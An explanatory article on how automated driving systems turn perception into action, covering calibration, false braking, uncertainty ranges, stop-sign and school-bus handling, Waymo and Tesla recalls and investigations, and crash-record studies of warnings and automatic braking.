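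A calibrated model can be useless. If one moment in a million precedes a collision, a model that always outputs a probability of one in a million is perfectly calibrated, but a car that relied on it would never brake. Simeone uses a predictor of this kind to show that calibration is separate from accuracy, and designers need both.

Engineers usually check calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the observed frequency. It considers only the most likely outcome, and Simeone warns that the result depends on the number and width of the bins, which are arbitrary. The bins can also hide the errors that matter for braking. Suppose a model considers a collision unlikely at 10,000 moments. It correctly gives 9,900 of them a score of 0.1%, but it gives the other 100 a score of 0.5% when the true probability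 is 5%. If all 10,000 fall into one bin, the average score is 0.10% and the true average is 0.15%. The model looks well calibrated, but the car fails to brake in 100 cases where it should, and about five of them end in a crash.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to measure calibration by its effect on decisions instead. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of decisions that depend on the weather, argues that forecasts need good calibration only where the possible actions have equal expected costs. A car with a 1% threshold brakes whether the score is 60% or 80%, but confusing 0.5% with 2% changes whether it brakes.

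*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures this by how much a decision maker loses by trusting the score. For a car, if the harm of each kind of braking mistake is known, that loss is the extra harm from braking at the wrong times. The harm varies with speed and traffic, so a measure should cover many decision makers at once, but such measures can be hard to estimate from limited data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) claims the first measure that limits the loss to any decision maker and can also be estimated from samples at close to the best possible rate. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) has a more modest goal: the benefit a user expects from acting on the model should match the benefit the user gets. Checking this would show a carmaker when a braking system is going to perform badly, though it does not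 ensure the best decision.

Data remain scarce even with better measures. Among 1,000 cases with a true collision probability of 1%, chance will usually produce between 4 and 16 collisions. Near-crashes are rare, and in most of them somebody brakes, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if nobody had braked.

If a model is miscalibrated, engineers can partly correct it by rescaling its scores. Common methods such as Platt scaling fit a few parameters to labelled data that was not used in training. With so few parameters, the correction may fit common scores well and still be wrong for scores near 1%.

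### Rare emergencies and false alarms

An emergency braking system has to correctly identify an event that almost never happens. Because it makes so many decisions, even a low false alarm rate can cause frequent false braking. For illustration, if a system makes 10 decisions a second and a false alarm begins once in every 100,000 decisions, the car brakes falsely once every 10,000 seconds, or about every 2.8 hours.

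Suppose the driver needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours and the system never misses an emergency. The car then brakes falsely 360 times for each real emergency, so any given automatic braking has a 0.28% chance of being needed. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false braking, the 360 false brakings do more than three times as much harm as the one collision the system prevents would have done, and the driver would be better off without the system.

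A calibrated score would reflect this rarity: it would be 0.28% at each of these alarms, too low to pass the 1% threshold. The problem arises when engineers test or train a model on data in which emergencies are more common than on the road. If half the cases in the data were emergencies, the same system's alarms would be right 99.999% of the time.

A common remedy is to wait for confirmation, as trackers do. Waiting for three positive decisions in a row delays braking by 0.2 seconds, or 2.7 metres at 30 mph. If the errors were independent, three false positives in a row would occur about once in three million years of driving, but false alarms tend to persist, as misses do. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing from one decision to the next, 81% last long enough to trigger the brakes, and the car brakes falsely every 3.4 hours. If the chance is 50%, a quarter last that long,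 and the car brakes falsely every 11 hours. Even then, it brakes falsely 90 times for each real emergency, just under the 100 at which the system stops being worthwhile.

How much confirmation helps therefore depends on how long errors last, which cannot be determined from the error rate alone. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models missed detections as a Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of the next state depends on the present one, so a miss can make another miss more likely. The paper applies this model to a car that automatically follows another, and derives a condition under which the average squared error in following stays within a limit. This limit does not rule out an occasional collision, but the method avoids assuming that errors in different frames are independent.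 The same kind of chain can describe false alarms that persist.

Waiting also makes the car miss real emergencies. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* ran a second set of simulations in which other road users crossed the car's path. Once an object had been visible for three scans, the system generally braked only after several urgent frames in a row. It braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 harmless encounters (1.12%) but failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (24%).

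Whether the designers should require fewer urgent frames before braking depends on how often dangerous crossings occur, which the simulation cannot show. The current requirement looks far too strict if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false brake. But the simulation contained roughly one avoidable collision for every two harmless encounters, and real roads contain vastly more harmless ones. At the simulated rate of false braking, a car that had ten harmless encounters an hour would brake unnecessarily about every nine hours.

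Uber used an extreme form of the same remedy when it delayed emergency braking by one second, and the delay played a part in the Tempe crash. A car moving at 44 mph travels about 20 metres in that time.

### Warning, light braking and full braking

Besides braking fully or doing nothing, a car can sound a warning or brake lightly. Each response does a different amount of harm if no collision was coming, and each leaves some harm unprevented if one was. In the illustrative table below, one false full braking counts as 1 unit of harm, and a collision in which the car does nothing counts as 100.

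| Response | Cost if no collision was coming | Cost if a collision was coming | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | Below 0.1% |
| Warning | 0.05 | 50 | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Light braking | 0.3 | 30 | 1.2% to 2.3% |
| Full braking | 1 | 0 | Above 2.3% |

The warning starts at a very low probability because a false warning does so little harm. Having the gentler responses available also raises the threshold for full braking from 1% to 2.3%, since full braking now has to be better than both light braking and doing nothing.

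Light braking also reduces the risk of waiting to confirm a hazard. Suppose a car at 60 mph takes half a second to confirm a hazard before braking at 7 m/s². If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that half second, it stops four metres shorter than if it had coasted. If the hazard disappears, the car has lost only about 2 mph.

Regulators require this kind of sequence. When a car is closing too fast to avoid a vehicle ahead, the 2020 UN text requires a collision warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, if the system can anticipate the crash that early. At 50 km/h, the car covers 11 metres in that time. If the system detects the danger later, it must warn the driver immediately. For pedestrians, the warning must come no later than the braking. The system may stop braking if the danger passes, and the driver can override it. The US standard also calls for a warning before braking, except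 when adaptive cruise control is already controlling the speed.

A collision warning is useful only to a driver who would otherwise react too late, and reaction times differ between drivers. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers* (2014) simulated warnings timed to keep the probability of an accident at 1%, and counted a warning as false if the driver would have braked in time without it. When the system used one distribution of reaction times for the whole population, some drivers received many more false alarms than others. Timing the warnings to each driver reduced the total number of false alarms, but a trade-off between false alarms and accidents remained.

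A car can brake lightly by mistake and still pass the US test for false activation. In the test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. It passes if its automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

### When the probabilities are unknown

The discussion so far has assumed that we can assign a probability to a collision. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk, where the outcome is uncertain but its probabilities are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where the probabilities are partly or wholly unknown. They define safety as reducing both for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Training a model to minimise its average error addresses only risk.

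A car's predictions are subject to epistemic uncertainty whenever the road differs from the model's training data. The model's output then reflects the assumptions built into its design, and its score can be high without data to support it. Varshney and Alemzadeh caution against treating distance from the model's decision boundary, the line between "brake" and "don't brake", as a sign of confidence in such cases, because the boundary itself may not be based on any data.

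One standard response is to let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person, which suits a hospital or a bank. The authors argue that a system with only milliseconds to act can only use something like a dead man's switch, which stops the operation in a reasonable way. On a busy motorway, though, an abrupt stop is the same harm that designers fear from false braking. Slowing down earlier is a better default, because at 25 mph the car in the first example needs 12 metres to stop instead of 17, whatever the uncertain object turns out to be.

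Another approach replaces the single probability with a range, and the car acts on the worst value in it. By Simeone's formula, an estimate of a yes-or-no outcome from *n* independent examples of the same situation may be off by up to √(2.19/*n*) at 95% confidence. After 1,000 collision-free examples, the worst case is still 4.7%, so a car with a 1% threshold would brake every time. It would need about 22,000 such examples before it could drive on. The formula is deliberately general, and a sharper calculation for the special case of no collisions lowers that to about 300, but the car would still brake for anything it has rarely seen.

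Conformal prediction is an easier way to get a range, because engineers don't need to know the underlying probabilities. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead. Engineers take 999 labelled cases that the model was not trained on, measure its error in each and sort the errors by size. To be right 99% of the time, they take the 990th smallest error, say 3 metres, and add that margin on both sides of every new estimate. If the model's estimate is 40 metres, the range is 37 to 43 metres, and the car uses 37 metres to decide when to brake.

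Simeone justifies planning for the worst value in the range. If the range contains the true value with 99% probability, the outcome will be at least as good as the planned worst case with at least 99% probability. For a decision maker who cares more about that guarantee than about the average outcome, a well-chosen range is as good as knowing all the probabilities. This result requires the 99% to hold in each situation separately. Conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over all situations, for which a similar but weaker result exists.

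A range that is right 99% of the time on average can be right much less often at night. If 95% of driving takes place by day, and the range is right 99.5% of the time by day, it is right only 89.5% of the time at night. The method also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the 999 old ones. Snow, a new camera or an unfamiliar city breaks this assumption, and these are the conditions in which the margin matters most.

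If a car makes 10 decisions a second, an error rate of 1% means one error every 10 seconds on average. Lowering the rate to one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 labelled cases. With that minimum, the margin would equal the largest error among them, which might be so large that the car could hardly drive. The guarantee also limits how often the true value falls outside the range, but not by how much. A car that planned for 37 metres might have only 36.5 metres, or only 10. Simeone suggests judging safety by the average result within the worst 1% of cases, which gives more weight to the larger shortfall.

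## From recognising a stop sign to obeying it

Even when a detector correctly identifies a stop sign and gives it a well-calibrated score, the car can still do the wrong thing. The sign applies to only some of the traffic at a junction. The planner has to determine whether this car must stop, where to stop and when to go again.

Sign recognition in most cars has never had to support those decisions. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, note that it still only informs the driver. Tesla's stop-sign feature is an exception, but a driver supervises it. A robotaxi has nobody behind the wheel, so its software normally has to make those decisions itself.

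### What the planner has to work out

The planner has to work out which road the sign applies to. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a sign 60 metres away appears 100 pixels to the right of the image's centre, the sign stands 6 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight. It could be on the verge of the car's own road or on the strip between that road and a parallel service road. The direction the sign faces and a map both help, but a lorry can knock a post askew and a map can be out of date.

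US traffic laws typically require a driver to stop at the painted line, before the crosswalk if there is no line, or at the edge of the crossing road if there is neither. The sign usually stands at a different point along the road, and if it is four metres past the line, a car that stops level with it may block the crosswalk. The planner therefore has to adjust the stopping point once the camera detects the line, or take the stopping point from a map if snow has covered the paint.

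At an all-way stop, where every approach has a sign, US drivers generally go in the order in which they arrive, so the software has to store that order. If a passing van hides a waiting car for long enough, the tracker may delete the car's track and later give it a new one, and the planner could then treat the car as the latest arrival. The planner also has to predict whether the other drivers will keep to the order. If the automated car moves only when that prediction is certain, it may never leave a busy junction, because other drivers will go out of turn.

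At a two-way stop, the cross traffic does not stop, so the planner has to find a gap. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² and must travel 15 metres to clear the crossing road needs about 3.9 seconds. In that time, a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h covers 54 metres and one at 80 km/h covers 86 metres. If a parked van limits the view to 40 metres, the cameras cannot show whether the gap is long enough, and the car has to creep forward until they cover more of the road.

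Some stop signs are handheld. A road worker can turn one round to show "slow", and a crossing guard carries one into the road. These signs apply only while someone is displaying them, and only to the traffic they face. Some production cars have a sign memory, so they might still plan to stop after the worker has left.

US school buses carry a stop sign on a hinged arm. The bus driver swings it out and switches on flashing red lights while children get on or off. A driver at an ordinary stop sign may continue once the way is clear, but a driver stopped for a school bus has to wait until the signals stop, even if the road looks empty.

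Ullrich and colleagues use a waiting school bus to show why an empty stretch of road is not always safe to drive on. They compare two scenes with similar amounts of free space. On a motorway with a queue in the right lane, a car can use the free space normally. On a street with a school on one side and a school bus on the other, just after classes have ended, children may step out between the parked vehicles, so even the speed limit may be too fast. A human driver would also consider whether it was a school day or a holiday, and Ullrich and colleagues think people are still better than software at combining such clues.

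### When the sign is missing

Research on altered signs concentrates on making a detector fail. Researchers usually set up a game in which the attacker wins by causing a labelling error. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that this game may leave out something important about the system's security if the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal without a labelling error.

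Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it down or put a bag over it, which is easier than disguising it to fool the detector. The detector then makes no labelling error, because no sign is visible. Storms and overgrown branches have the same effect, so a car has to be safe at junctions without a visible sign even if nobody attacks it. A car that is safe there is also better protected against a disguised sign. The same argument applies to unneeded stops, because holding up a real stop sign is easier than designing a sticker that a detector mistakes for one.

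An attacker might still prefer to disguise a stop sign rather than remove it, because drivers soon report a missing sign, while a sticker that affects only machines could stay in place for months. Gilmer and colleagues do not rule out such cases, but they want researchers who study a kind of attack on security grounds to describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would use it.

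A car has to approach any junction with a poor view as though the other road might have priority if it is to be safe without the sign. Suppose the side roads come into view only 20 metres before the junction. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds can stop in that distance from about 36 km/h, so it should approach no faster. Slowing this much at every junction with a poor view lengthens journeys and can surprise the driver behind, so designers have good reason to use signs and maps whenever they can.

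This approach helps prevent collisions but does not make the car obey the law. A car that slows down, detects nobody and drives on has still run the stop sign. This is especially dangerous at a school bus, because the law makes drivers wait for children they may not have seen.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached the right-hand side of a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing close to children who were getting off, and drove along the other side, past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation on 17 October. Waymo's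 cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Since May, Atlanta's school district had recorded six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 in the school year that began that summer. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the Austin district's letter about one of them, in which a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

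Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August, deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

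The cars had already begun to yield to the bus, so a better stop-sign detector would not have prevented this. The software wrongly predicted that they were obstructing the bus, and it put the rule about not obstructing buses ahead of the rule about waiting for them. Waymo's remedy reversed that priority, so a car that makes the same wrong prediction should now stay where it is while the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.

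Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while studying a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owns, so none had to go to a garage. Waymo told NHTSA that no collisions had resulted and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability reduces the danger, but a car may have too little distance to stop if a child runs out from behind the bus.

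At least some of the cars probably passed buses for reasons other than the August release. The first of the six Atlanta cases happened in May. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, whereas the Austin district had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

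BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin district listed at least five violations that happened after Waymo told it about a fix. Some of these may have involved the old software, because the district wrote its letter on 20 November, only three days after Waymo had updated the last cars. The violations are therefore weaker evidence against the fix than they seem.

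### Whether to keep driving

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

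That may be true, because human drivers also pass school buses illegally. But drivers make such mistakes separately, while a software fault can affect thousands of cars until the company corrects it. Philip Koopman, who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic laws. He points out that instead of withdrawing its cars, Waymo could have put safety drivers in them. The cars could then have stayed in service while Waymo checked the fix.

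### After the fix

An empty Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 12 January 2026, for a different reason. The NTSB gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody crashed.

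Here the car acted correctly until a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. The expected-cost rule for braking shows how much evidence the car should have needed before moving. Suppose that passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as harmful as waiting needlessly for half a minute. The car should then wait unless the probability that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. If that probability is 50% before the assistant replies, and the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, a "no" lowers it only to 1%, which is still ten times too high. With these figures, the car would need further evidence, such as a second answer or several clear images of a folded stop arm.

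The NTSB is also investigating a second Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus, on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had fixed the fault. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the company had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

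The fact that most incidents came after the fix does not by itself show that the fix failed. Waymo's cars used the faulty release widely for only about two months, and the query came almost a year after the fix. If there had been 30 incidents in those two months and 31 in the following twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 15 to fewer than three. The real rates are not public because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing. Still, the later incidents mean that the fix did not remove every cause, and the January case shows that one remaining cause involved remote assistance.

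Waymo's reply is hard to assess too. The absence of citations since March could reflect a real improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it, often with a camera on the bus, and issues a ticket. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall for another fault in which detection did not lead to the right action. On faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

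### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla designed some of its cars to roll through stop signs, whereas Waymo did not intend its cars to pass school buses. In early 2022, Tesla recalled cars running a test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed on city streets. The software could drive slowly through an all-way stop without halting if it detected no relevant traffic nearby. Tesla removed the function with a software update.

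Many human drivers also roll through stop signs. At 5 mph, a car with a 0.3-second braking delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s² stops in about a metre, but this short distance protects a pedestrian only if the software detects them. The car rolled through only when its software had detected nobody, so the manoeuvre was least safe when the detector had missed someone. A full stop gives some protection against such misses. During a two-second stop, a camera takes about 60 more images of the junction, and a pedestrian hidden by a parked car has time to step into view. The law also requires the stop whether or not anyone is there. More accurate sign recognition would not have changed the car's behaviour, because the software already recognised the sign and was designed to let the car roll through.

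NHTSA later opened a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving over traffic-law violations. BGR reported in December 2025 that 58 incident reports had prompted it. A report that a car ran a red light does not show whether the software missed the light, applied it to the wrong lane, or detected it and drove on. These errors need different fixes, so investigators need the car's internal records as well as video of the junction.

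### End-to-end models

Engineers can distinguish such errors most easily when the software has separate parts that record what they pass to one another. End-to-end models can make this harder, because the simplest kind need not contain anything that corresponds to "stop sign, score 0.8". Early versions mapped a camera image directly to a steering angle. Such a model might stop at signs only because the human drivers in its training data did.

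Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of work up to June 2026, explain why researchers wanted to remove the boundaries between parts. Engineers often train a detector to score well on detection, which is only weakly related to driving well. The detector may gain as much credit for finding a sign on a side street as for finding the one that applies to the car. Each part also discards information, as when a list contains only "pedestrian, 20 metres" and omits that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Training the whole system for the final driving task lets it keep the details that help with driving, including some that no engineer thought to list.

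Most current designs are less opaque than the early ones. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if it is trained to produce the final driving action or path, even when it has learned intermediate stages. UniAD, an influential research system, still detects and tracks objects, builds a map and predicts how other road users will move, but its developers organised all these tasks around planning the car's path. Engineers can inspect such intermediate outputs after a failure, but the outputs may not fully explain the car's choice, because the planning stage can also use information inside the model that never appears in them.

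A model trained to imitate people also learns their bad habits. If many drivers in the training data roll through stop signs, the model will tend to do so too. Imitation is also difficult at junctions, where the same image can call for a left turn on one trip and a right turn on another, so later models also take the route as input. Some recent systems also describe the scene or their reasoning in words. Guan and colleagues ask whether this language improves the driving or only provides an explanation. A plausible explanation would not prove that the stated reason caused the model's action.

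It is hard to tell how widely carmakers use these models. Guan and colleagues excluded purely proprietary systems when there was too little technical detail to compare them, so most of their examples come from published research. In January 2026, Ullrich and colleagues described separate modules as the main design, with learned models increasingly used inside them. Waymo's recall filing suggests that its 2025 software kept at least some functions separate, because the company could trace the school-bus fault to a change in one prediction method and its effect on an older feature.

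Waymo found that cause within about six weeks of the first known incident and could state the remedy as a rule. With a single model that output only a path, its engineers would have had to search for the cause indirectly. For example, they could have replayed the scene with the stop arm removed or folded to see whether the planned path changed. If the path stayed the same, the model was probably ignoring the arm; otherwise, something else in the scene had probably outweighed it. They could then have retrained the model with more examples of cars waiting for buses, but this might also have changed how the car behaved at ordinary stop signs, so earlier test results might no longer have applied.

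Separate modules do not remove this problem. According to Ullrich and colleagues, they appeal to safety engineers mainly because a company can update one module without proving the whole system safe again, provided the module meets its specification. But when Waymo changed how its cars predicted the intentions of other road users, a previously harmless feature began sending cars past school buses. Ullrich and colleagues expect checks on individual modules to become less adequate as prediction and planning influence each other more. Each module can then pass its own tests and exchange only permitted values with the others while the car still does the wrong thing.

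## Warning a driver and braking for the driver

When a car predicts a collision, it can sound a chime or apply the brakes. Both responses may use the same camera, tracker and collision estimate, but the chime leaves much more for the driver to do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a widely used way to describe the difference. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do anything from none to all of the work at each stage.

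| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign icon | Car finds the sign | Car identifies it | Driver | Driver |
| Forward collision warning | Car measures distance and speed | Car predicts a collision | Driver, prompted by the chime | Driver |
| Speed limiter that reads signs | Car finds the sign | Car works out the limit | Car, unless the driver overrides it | Car |
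| AEB | Car measures distance and speed | Car predicts a collision | Car, unless the driver overrides it | Car |

One feature can also automate two decisions to different degrees. Tesla's stop-sign feature slows the car on its own but needs the driver's confirmation to continue. This leaves the driver to decide when to continue, which is usually the more dangerous decision to get wrong.

Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They would therefore judge a design first by its effects on the person: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They would then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. A designer would first need to know whether a chime gives a driver who has looked away from the road enough time to respond.

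### Crash records with and without braking

Some cars have forward collision warning without automatic braking, so researchers can compare the two in crash records. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, Cicchino (2017) used police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014. Where a system was optional, she compared cars that had it with cars of the same model without it, counting crashes per insured vehicle per year. Volvo fitted a low-speed braking system as standard on two models, so she compared those with other luxury cars and SUVs of similar size. The Volvo system worked at up to 19 mph and braked without warning the driver.

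| System | Hitting the vehicle ahead | Hitting it, with injuries | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 27% fewer | 20% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Low-speed braking, no warning | 43% fewer | 45% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Warning plus braking at higher speeds | 50% fewer | 56% fewer | 20% more |

These figures imply that, out of 100 crashes in which a car with neither system hits the vehicle ahead, 73 would still happen with a warning and 50 with both a warning and automatic braking. Adding braking would therefore prevent about a third of the crashes that still happen with a warning alone. For crashes with injuries, the share is 45%.

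These comparisons have weaknesses. People who pay extra for a safety system may drive more carefully or cover different distances than other drivers. Cicchino controlled for other factors that affect crash risk, but insurance and crash records contain little about how carefully someone drives. The mix of carmakers also differed between the warning-only group and the braking group, so other differences between the cars may explain some of the gap. The estimates were also sensitive to the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Cicchino did the research, first announced a reduction of about 40% for automatic braking. According to a note added to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), the figure became 50% after another carmaker supplied information and some states added another year of crashes.

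Cicchino (2023), in *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes*, studied pickup truck crashes in 25 states from 2017 to 2020. Automatic emergency braking reduced the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead by 34%. Warnings alone did not change this overall risk, but they reduced the risk of such a crash with injuries by 22%. When trucks with warnings did crash, injuries were less likely, possibly because warned drivers often brake too late to avoid a crash but early enough to reduce its force.

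The main analysis in the pickup study used crashes in which a truck was hit from behind to measure how much it drove in traffic. That is reasonable if the system does not affect those crashes, but the 2017 results suggest that it does. If AEB makes a truck 20% more likely to be hit from behind, a true reduction of 21% in hitting other vehicles would look like 34%. If warnings reduce both kinds of crash by 13%, the method would show no effect.

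Cicchino also compared crashes per registered truck, which avoids this problem. The results for AEB were similar, so the bias is probably small. Only the overall effect of warnings differed, so the study's least secure finding is that warnings did not reduce the total number of crashes.

*Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems* studied the heaviest class of US lorry on limited-access highways from 2017 to 2019 and found that both warnings and automatic emergency braking help prevent lorries from running into other vehicles. Some warning systems have the practical advantage that owners can add them to lorries already on the road, so the benefits can arrive sooner and at lower cost.

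### False warnings and false braking

A driver who hears many false collision warnings learns to distrust them. If 19 of the last 20 warnings were false, checking the road before braking is reasonable, but a car at 60 mph travels 27 metres during a one-second check.

False warnings therefore make true ones less useful. In the earlier example, a collision counted as 100 units of harm and a warning was assumed to prevent half of that harm. A warning was then the best response when the probability of a collision was between 0.1% and 1.2%. If drivers come to ignore half of all warnings, a warning prevents only a quarter of the harm on average, and the range shrinks to between 0.2% and 0.6%. Above 0.6%, light braking becomes the better choice, so a carmaker that warns too readily can strengthen the case for automatic braking.

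Drivers can't ignore false braking the way they can ignore a false warning. They have to realise that nothing is there before they override it, and a car braking at 7 m/s² slows by about 16 mph every second.

The driver behind has even less chance to correct the mistake. Suppose two cars are travelling at 60 mph, 15 metres apart, and the first brakes by mistake at 7 m/s². The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the first car keeps braking, the second hits it about 2.2 seconds after the first began braking, at a closing speed of 23 mph. If the first car stops braking after one second, the second driver avoids it by 4.5 metres. How long a car brakes by mistake can therefore matter as much as how hard it brakes, and software that rechecks its prediction while braking may be able to release the brakes in time.

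Correct braking can also surprise the driver behind. The 20% increase in being hit from behind in Cicchino's 2017 study includes both correct and false braking, and crash reports of this kind can't easily separate the two. Warnings alone reduced these crashes, perhaps because a warned driver starts braking earlier and can brake less hard.

The increase should matter less as more of the cars behind also have AEB. If AEB halves a car's chance of hitting the car ahead, AEB in the car ahead raises that chance by 20%, and the two effects simply multiply, then a fleet in which every car had AEB would have 0.5 × 1.2, or 60%, of the original number of rear-end crashes. That is a 40% reduction, whereas a fleet-wide estimate that ignored the effect on the cars behind would be 50%.

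### Speed limiters that read signs

Since July 2024, the European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars. The system uses a camera, map data or both to work out the speed limit, and responds if the car exceeds it. Carmakers can choose whether it sounds a warning, vibrates, makes the accelerator pedal push back against the driver's foot, or limits the speed by reducing engine power. In every version, the driver can still go faster by pressing the pedal, and can switch the system off until the car next starts.

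The rule therefore covers both warnings and automatic action, but a false reading does less harm here than in emergency braking because the car slows gradually, which gives the driver time to correct it. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a main road when its camera reads a 50 km/h sign meant for a road alongside, one of the errors Toyota lists in its manual. If the limiter reduces power so that the car slows at 1 m/s², it takes 14 seconds to reach 50 km/h. The driver will probably notice within two or three seconds and press the accelerator. Emergency braking at 7 m/s² would slow the car by the same amount in two seconds.

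Intervening rather than just warning should also make less difference for speeding than for collisions. Drivers who speed by accident can respond to a chime within a few seconds, usually soon enough, and those who speed on purpose can ignore the chime or override the limiter by pressing harder on the accelerator. The limiter helps most with people who are willing to slow down but keep drifting above the limit.

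An error is harder to notice when the system's speed limit is too high. If the car misses a 50 km/h sign and keeps the previous limit of 70, neither the warning nor the limiter responds when the car travels at 70. A driver who has come to rely on the system instead of watching for signs may not notice the error. A crash at 70 km/h involves almost twice the energy of one at 50.

### Supervising a system that usually works

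Relying on the system is more dangerous when it drives continuously. AEB intervenes only in an emergency, so the driver has to pay attention the rest of the time. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed for hours while the driver watches for mistakes. If it makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours, the driver may spend 99 hours learning that nothing happens when they look away. With a more reliable system, the driver has even longer to learn this before the first dangerous mistake. The operator in the Tempe crash had also stopped watching the road.

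NHTSA found this problem in Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) summarises NHTSA's findings. Autopilot encouraged confidence because it did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, but its controls did too little to keep drivers attentive. In the crashes NHTSA examined, drivers took evasive action late or not at all. NHTSA also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla responded with a recall. NHTSA then counted another 20 crashes and began investigating whether the remedy was adequate.

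Misunderstanding the system only partly explains why drivers become complacent. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. The others could still become complacent, because a driver can know that they are responsible and still expect, from experience, that the car will drive safely for a few seconds.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The court's order came in a lawsuit over such a case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane rural road with almost no lighting. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee had reached 62 mph by pressing the accelerator. He dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction with a stop sign.

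The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

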